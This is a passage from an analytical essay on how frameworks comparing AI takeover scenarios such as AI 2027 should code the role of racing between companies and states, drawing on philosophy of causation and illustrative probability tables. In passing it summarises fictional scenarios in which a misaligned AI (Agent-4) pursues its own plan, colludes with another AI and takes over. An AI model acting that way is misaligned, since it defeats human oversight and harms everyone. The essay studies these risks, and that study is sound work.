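| Amodei | Lower if companies use the time | Lower, because caution costs nobody a lead |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Unclear, since the threat of sabotage goes too | Unclear; depends on the developers' own caution |
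| AI Futures Project | Lower if governments restrain companies | Much lower if a decade is enough for alignment |

Neither these positions nor the older stories make racing necessary for takeover. In the brain-in-a-box story, for example, a single project can misjudge its AI without any rival. One such plausible route is enough to show that racing isn't necessary, but it doesn't show how often takeover would happen that way.

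How much racing raises the probability depends mostly on how much time alignment takes. Suppose a race leaves developers three months to make a powerful AI safe, and a world without one leaves them five years. If they need less than three months, they succeed either way. If they need more than five years, they fail either way. Ending the race prevents a takeover only when the time needed falls between the two. The percentages here are invented and assume that failure always leads to takeover:

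| View of alignment | Needs under 3 months | Needs 3 months to 5 years | Needs over 5 years | Risk with a race | Risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably easy | 90% | 8% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Uncertain | 20% | 50% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| Extremely hard | 0% | 5% | 95% | 100% | 95% |

Someone who thinks alignment is probably easy would attribute four fifths of a small takeover risk to racing, while someone who thinks it is extremely hard would attribute a twentieth of a very large risk to it. Ending the race lowers the estimated risk most, by 50 percentage points, for someone whose view falls between these. Two people can therefore agree about what happened in Washington and Beijing but disagree about whether racing matters, because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

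The last column also assumes that developers without rivals would wait the five years. Amodei begins his essay with his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later. A company with no competitors could likewise argue against waiting because people would die of diseases that AI might have helped cure sooner.

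## Should racing be coded as a cause, a condition or a separate dimension?

Anyone who compares takeover scenarios in a table has to decide whether to code racing as a cause of the takeover, a condition under which it happens, or a separate dimension on which every scenario gets a value, as with speed. This choice affects which scenarios look alike. It also affects what readers can learn from AI 2027, where the United States and China race in both endings but only one ending is a complete takeover.

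### Causes and background conditions

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) starts with a house fire that investigators blame on an electrical short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, because the house wouldn't have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or if there had been a sprinkler in the right spot. But it was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough to cause the fire. Mackie calls this an "inus" condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

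In symbols, A is an inus condition of P if P happens exactly when

(A and X) or Y

holds, and neither A nor X is enough without the other. X stands for everything else that had to be in place alongside A, and Y for all the other ways of getting P.

In the race ending of AI 2027, P is the takeover and A is a Chinese rival two months behind. X includes a misaligned Agent-4, inconclusive evidence about it, and the lack of any agreement with China. Y covers takeovers that need no rival, such as the brain-in-a-box story. Calling the race a cause in this sense means claiming that X would not have been enough without the race. The claim is false if the executives would have kept Agent-4 running anyway to protect their own positions. It allows that some races don't lead to takeover and that some takeovers don't need a race.

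Mackie adds that every question about causes has a "causal field", the range of cases in which someone is looking for a difference. If a doctor asks why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier, his recent exposure to radiation may be the answer. If the doctor asks why he has cancer when other men with the same exposure don't, radiation can't be the answer, because they were all exposed. Likewise, a race can't explain why one company lost control of its AI when its rivals in the same race kept control of theirs. Mackie thinks it is largely arbitrary whether a feature belongs to the field or counts as a possible cause, but nobody can treat it both ways at once. A framework that covers only takeovers under US–China rivalry therefore can't also list that rivalry as a cause.

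The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to work out how people ordinarily separate causes from "mere conditions". As Lipton (1992) explains in *Causation Outside the Law*, they took a cause to be a voluntary human act or something abnormal in the circumstances. When an arsonist burns down a house, people blame the arsonist, even though the fire also needs oxygen. But oxygen could be the cause of a fire in a laboratory designed to contain none.

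What seems abnormal also depends on the observer. In one of their examples, an Indian peasant blames a famine on drought, while an international food agency blames the government for not building up reserves. Similarly, a scholar of great-power politics may regard rivalry as normal and a deceptive AI as unusual, while an alignment researcher who expects models to deceive may find the two-month gap more unusual. They would code the same story differently while agreeing on everything that happens in it.

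Hart and Honoré also let a later voluntary act displace an earlier cause. If one man drops a lighted cigarette in the bracken and another pours petrol on the dying flames, the second man caused the forest fire. In AI 2027, the race begins, then the committee votes, then Agent-4 carries out its plan. If an AI's plan counts as a voluntary act, a strict coder might therefore name only Agent-4 as the cause. But Hart and Honoré make an exception for opportunities that people are known to exploit. Leaving a car unlocked overnight in New York is still one of the causes of its theft. The committee had heard a similar warning about Agent-4, so its vote would still count as a cause.

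Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds that experimental psychology supports both main principles of commonsense causation, abnormality and choice. Coders who rely on intuition will therefore probably notice the committee's vote more readily than the rivalry behind it.

Lipton objects that many causes are normal, as when an elderly person dies of pneumonia. He proposes instead that a cause must significantly raise the likelihood of the effect and must mark a difference between the case where the effect happened and a comparable case where it didn't. In one of his examples, a driver speeds for a while, slows to a normal speed, and then collides with a lorry at a junction. If he had never sped, he would not have reached the junction at that moment. But the speeding didn't make an accident there more likely, so people don't call it the cause.

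Racing would resemble the early speeding if it only brought superintelligence forward, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Without the race, the 2030 takeover would not have happened, but a takeover at some point would have been about as likely. On Lipton's account, a coder who accepted their view could not code racing as a cause, even though it changed the date of the takeover.

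### Risk factors and structural risk

The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) offers a way to describe racing without deciding which event was the cause. It separates existential risks from existential risk factors, which may not be existential risks in themselves but make a catastrophe more likely or make people less able to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might never threaten human survival directly but could push countries to develop more dangerous weapons. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Ord's definition.

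Ord measures what a factor contributes by comparing two probabilities:

Pr(X | f = f_sq) − Pr(X | f = f_min)

X is an existential catastrophe, f_sq is the factor's current level, and f_min is the lowest level people could achieve. In the invented figures used earlier, someone uncertain about alignment put the risk of takeover at 80 per cent with a race and 30 per cent without one. If people could end the race completely, its contribution would be 50 percentage points. If they could only reduce it to a milder race with a 60 per cent risk, its contribution would be 20 points.

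The contributions of different factors can add up to more than the total risk. Suppose takeover has a 40 per cent chance and can happen only if there is both a race and a misaligned AI. Removing either would reduce the chance to zero, so each contributes 40 percentage points, for a total of 80. A coder therefore can't assign half the blame to the race and half to misalignment.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat an AI arms race as a risk factor. They argue that a growing sense of an arms race could make countries less willing to cooperate, discourage safety precautions and encourage investment in autonomous weapons. They also consider a race between a state and a multinational company, which most of the recent scenarios leave out. Their approach suits racing well, because it covers both a developer that takes a risk and a government that can't agree to stop. But the formula needs probabilities,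 and a single scenario such as AI 2027 doesn't supply any, so a reader can't use it to calculate how much racing contributed.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structural risk is harder to code as a column. In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's summary, it concerns how an AI system affects its surroundings, whereas in most takeover scenarios the surroundings affect what people do with AI. Both happen in AI 2027, where a model is stolen because it is valuable, and the shortened lead then becomes an argument for keeping Agent-4. Anyone splitting causes and effects into separate columns would have to choose where this loop starts.

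### Where existing schemes put racing

Part of the confusion comes from the word "risk". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) lists four things that writers mean by it: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. A list of AI risks can therefore easily contain both events and causes.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, gives racing its own category, alongside malicious use, organisational risks and rogue AIs. A race can explain why people fail to prevent the damage that rogue AIs cause, so a single scenario can easily belong to both categories. AI 2027 does, and it would also fall under organisational risks because OpenBrain habitually ignores its alignment staff. The paper discusses how a race could make the other dangers worse, but assigning each scenario to only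 one category would lose that connection.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues launched in 2024, sorts risks by subject and separately by cause. By subject, competitive dynamics falls under socioeconomic and environmental harms, while AI that pursues its own goals falls under AI system safety. The maintainers later added a subdomain for risks from interactions between AI systems, which would fit the bargain between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2. Someone coding AI 2027 would therefore need at least three entries in two domains.

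The repository's causal list has three variables: whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether they intended it, and whether it arose before or after deployment. None of these records why the humans acted as they did. A committee that kept a doubtful model out of fear would get the same values as one that kept it for profit. Agent-4 would also be awkward to code for timing, because OpenBrain had deployed it only internally.

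Clarke and Martin's arrangement is closer to usable because it makes competitive pressures one variable among several, though it doesn't separate companies from states. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats race dynamics as an amplifier, which is close to Ord's idea of a risk factor. These schemes differ partly because a catalogue of dangers has to list racing so that nobody forgets it, while a comparison of scenarios has to record what racing did in each.

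### Taking the race away

One way to test whether racing caused a takeover is to ask whether the takeover would still have happened in the same scenario without racing. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Mackie's later account of causation supports it. According to *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, he thought people ordinarily believe that a cause is necessary in the circumstances, meaning that the effect would not have happened without it.

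The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes two kinds of case in which the but-for test gives strange results. If two hunters shoot a third person dead at the same moment, the victim would have died if only one had fired, yet both hunters seem responsible. Decisions raise a similar problem because people often act for several reasons at once. They may know that their reasons together were enough, but not whether they would have acted without one of them.

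Racing is hard to code as a cause of the 6–4 vote in AI 2027 because the story doesn't give each member's reasons for keeping Agent-4. A careful coder would have to write "unclear", or perhaps "probably".

Some legal theorists use a looser test, under which a factor is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome. Suppose the vote had been 8–2, a majority needed six votes, and one of the eight had voted to continue only because of DeepCent. Without DeepCent the vote would have been 7–3, so DeepCent fails the but-for test. But that member and any five of the others would form a majority in which every vote was needed, so DeepCent is a cause under the looser test. Two coders who agreed on every fact about the meeting could therefore disagree about whether DeepCent was a cause if they used different tests.

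Coders also need to agree on which competitors to remove when they test whether racing made a difference. Mackie describes two criminals, Smith and Jones, whose boss would have sent others if they hadn't committed the crime. The crime would have happened anyway, but Smith and Jones still caused it. Rivals can replace one another in the same way. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, OpenBrain would still have two American competitors a month behind it if China disappeared. A coder who removed only China might decide that racing made little difference at first, while one who removed every competitor would reach the opposite conclusion.

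The test works better on extreme scenarios. The brain-in-a-box story still reaches takeover without a race. Critch's Production Web requires competition between companies, but it could still happen if governments were at peace. Most recent scenarios are harder to judge because their developers are also optimistic, ambitious and short of evidence.

### Keeping the race and changing the ending

Another test is whether the outcome can vary while the race stays the same. In AI 2027, DeepCent is two months behind at the vote in both endings, so the race can't explain why the endings differ.

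The comparison can't show that racing matters less than the vote. In Lipton's example, plants do badly in front of a house and thrive behind it. The soil is the same in both places, so it can't explain the difference, but no plant would grow without it. A race that occurs in both endings could be just as necessary for a takeover. The comparison shows only that a race of that intensity doesn't guarantee a takeover in the world that Kokotajlo and colleagues describe.

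The race can be a cause under a different comparison. A company a year ahead would have had plenty of time to examine Agent-4, and OpenBrain's short lead is a good explanation of why it had so little. The race therefore explains the pressure on the committee, whose vote decided how to respond to it. If a coder writes "cause" without stating the comparison, readers have to guess whether the label refers to the pressure or the response.

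In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain and DeepCent both distrust their models and belong to the same race, but only OpenBrain slows down. A "race" column would have the same entry for both, even though their positions in the race help to explain why OpenBrain keeps control and DeepCent loses it. Recording how far ahead or behind each developer believes it is would show the difference.

Comparisons between scenarios by different writers are less informative. The Centre for Future Generations' *Arms race* has a rivalry much like the one in *AI 2027* but no takeover, and that difference may only reflect what its writers chose to vary.

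### Whether racing can vary by itself

Racing can be a separate dimension only if it can change while speed, polarity and alignment stay the same. It can still be correlated with them in practice, just as height and weight are separate measurements even though tall people tend to be heavier.

Speed is the easiest of the three to separate from racing. Companies compete for years in Production Web, while the jump to superintelligence in the brain-in-a-box story needs no competition. Racing and rapid progress often occur together, and the Centre for Future Generations ruled out scenarios with an arms race but no rapid progress. That choice limits which scenarios it sampled, but racing and speed can still be coded separately.

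Racing and polarity can vary separately, even though a race seems to require at least two competitors. Clarke and Martin's polarity variable records how many AI systems take over, not how many projects were competing beforehand. In Kokotajlo's older story of a soft takeoff, for example, a race leads to one system that defeats the rest. Racing can also continue without a serious rival, as when the Allies kept hurrying to build an atomic bomb after Germany had given up its full-scale effort. A world with only one serious project can therefore still involve racing, as long as coders define racing by what the decision-makers believe.

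Alignment also varies within a race, since the slowdown ending has one aligned AI and one misaligned AI. Racing may make misalignment more likely, but it doesn't determine which unwanted goal a model learns or how it learns that goal.

Racing therefore qualifies as a separate dimension if coders record perceived rivalry, but it only partly qualifies if they record just the number of projects. To record perceived rivalry, coders would sometimes have to infer what officials believe, because writers often describe what a government builds in more detail.

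### Five scenarios coded three ways

The next table codes five scenarios, with AI 2027's two endings in separate rows. The cause column records whether rivalry was a necessary part of what caused the takeover. The condition column records only whether rivalry was present. The dimension column shows how intense it was, judged from the gap, the stakes and the distrust between rivals.

| Scenario | Outcome | As a cause | As a condition | As a dimension |
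|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | Takeover | Probably | Present | High |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | Loss of control in China only | Yes, in China | Present | High |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | AIs receive three quarters of space | Yes, it gives Agent-4 a refuge | Present | High between companies, rising between states |
| Take-off, worse ending | Takeover | Probably, by the writers' assumption | Present | Medium |
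| Arms race | War or armed stand-off | No takeover to explain | Present | High |
| Brain in a box | Takeover | No | Optional | Any value |

If racing is coded as a cause, the AI Futures Project scenario is grouped with AI 2027 and Take-off, while brain in a box is separate. Arms race has no entry. This is the option's worst weakness, because a framework that covers only the causes of takeovers can't include races that end without one, so the resulting table can't show how often people race intensely and keep control.

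Coding racing as a condition puts every recent scenario in one group and brain in a box in another. Coders would seldom disagree, because it is easy to tell whether a story contains rivals. But the code can't distinguish recent scenarios from one another. It is most useful for comparing them as a group with scenarios written before 2023, when international rivalry was often optional.

Coding racing as a dimension groups Arms race with both endings of AI 2027. This grouping is the most interesting, because it puts a takeover, a partial loss of control and a war together, with racing at roughly the same intensity in each. It also hides the most about each story, because a single "high" rating doesn't show whether fear of a rival kept a model people had doubts about running, stopped a treaty or gave an AI somewhere to hide.

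Two coders would probably disagree about several of these entries. They might disagree about whether what happens in China makes the slowdown ending a takeover. They could also disagree about the AI Futures Project scenario, because the gap between its American companies is much smaller than the gap between the United States and China. One coder might rate Take-off as high because its developers refuse any delay that could give a rival six months.

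How much weight a coder gives racing also depends on where the coder starts the story. Lipton notes that when people judge whether an event made an effect more likely, they usually take everything that happened before that event as given. A coder who looks only at the vote of October 2027 would take the two-month gap as given and focus on the committee. A coder who starts at the beginning of 2027 would notice that OpenBrain's earlier hurry had made Agent-2 easier to steal, and would give racing a larger part because it had helped to create the gap.

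### Splitting the variable

Many of these disagreements come from coding several questions in one column. A framework could divide racing into four variables: the kind of contest, the perceived gap between rivals, the government's role, and the step at which rivalry affects the scenario. The government's role would show who can stop a model whose safety is in doubt. The step would show whether rivalry led people to deploy the model, prevented a halt, or gave the AI something to exploit.

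The drawback of adding dimensions is that there are few scenarios to fill the categories. Clarke and Martin's three main variables allow eight combinations if each has two values. Their seven stories cover seven of these, because two of the stories fit either kind of misalignment. A framework that added three kinds of contest, two sizes of gap, three levels of government control and three steps would have 432 combinations (8 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3). Even twenty scenarios would leave at least 412 empty, and two scenarios would rarely differ in only one respect.

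Empty combinations matter little for describing each story accurately, but they are a serious problem for comparing outcomes to show that one variable made the difference. With so many variables and so few stories, a researcher could find an apparent pattern for almost any variable. More detailed coding would also give coders more chances to disagree, especially about scenarios that never state a gap or explain a decision.

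How much to split should therefore depend on what the coding is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three uses of the word "cause": predicting what will happen, explaining what did happen, and assigning responsibility. A forecaster who wants to estimate the total danger from racing needs something like Ord's formula and many possible futures. An inquiry into a real disaster would focus most on the people who voted. A framework for comparing scenarios is mainly used for explanation, so it should record what rivalry changed in each story.

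None of the published schemes does this in quite the way that the three tests suggest. On the reasoning set out here, the best compromise is three columns:

- **Rival and perceived gap.** This names the competitor that the decision-makers fear and says how far away they think it is. Naming the competitor already shows whether the contest is between companies or states, so the kind of contest doesn't need its own column.
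- **Who decides.** This records whether the company, the government or both can stop a doubtful model. It stays separate because a government can take over a laboratory without a foreign race, after an accident for example.
- **What rivalry changed.** This names the decision or event that the coder thinks would have gone differently. It can be empty, and it can have an entry in a story that doesn't end in takeover.

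The entry for AI 2027's race ending would name DeepCent as the rival, believed to be two months behind, and record that executives and officials decide together. Under what rivalry changed, it would list the decision to keep Agent-4, marked "probable", and the President's refusal of a pause. The entry for the slowdown ending would list the same rival and decision-makers at the vote, but under what rivalry changed it would record that DeepCent's leaders chose a quick fix because they were behind. A reader could then see that the same race led to a mistake in each ending, though in different countries.

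Racing would then be a separate dimension in the first column, and the third column would hold claims about causes. Coders would need to state a comparison, such as "compared with a one-year lead", whenever they used the word "cause". They could then write without contradiction that racing probably caused the vote compared with a one-year lead, but did not cause the difference between the two endings.

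This arrangement still depends on judgement. To fill in "what rivalry changed", coders must answer the same hard question as in the but-for test, and some writers give too little detail for that. In those cases coders should write "not stated" rather than infer strong pressure from the fact that a disaster happened, an inference Clarke and Martin had to make for some of their seven stories. Using only the first two columns would be more reliable, but readers would have to work out for themselves why the race mattered.

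A small trial could show whether the third column is worth keeping. Two people could code the same ten scenarios independently and then compare their entries. If they usually named the same decision, the column would be measuring something in the scenarios. If they agreed about the gaps but named different decisions in most scenarios, the framework's designers should drop the column or ask the scenarios' writers which decisions they think would have changed.
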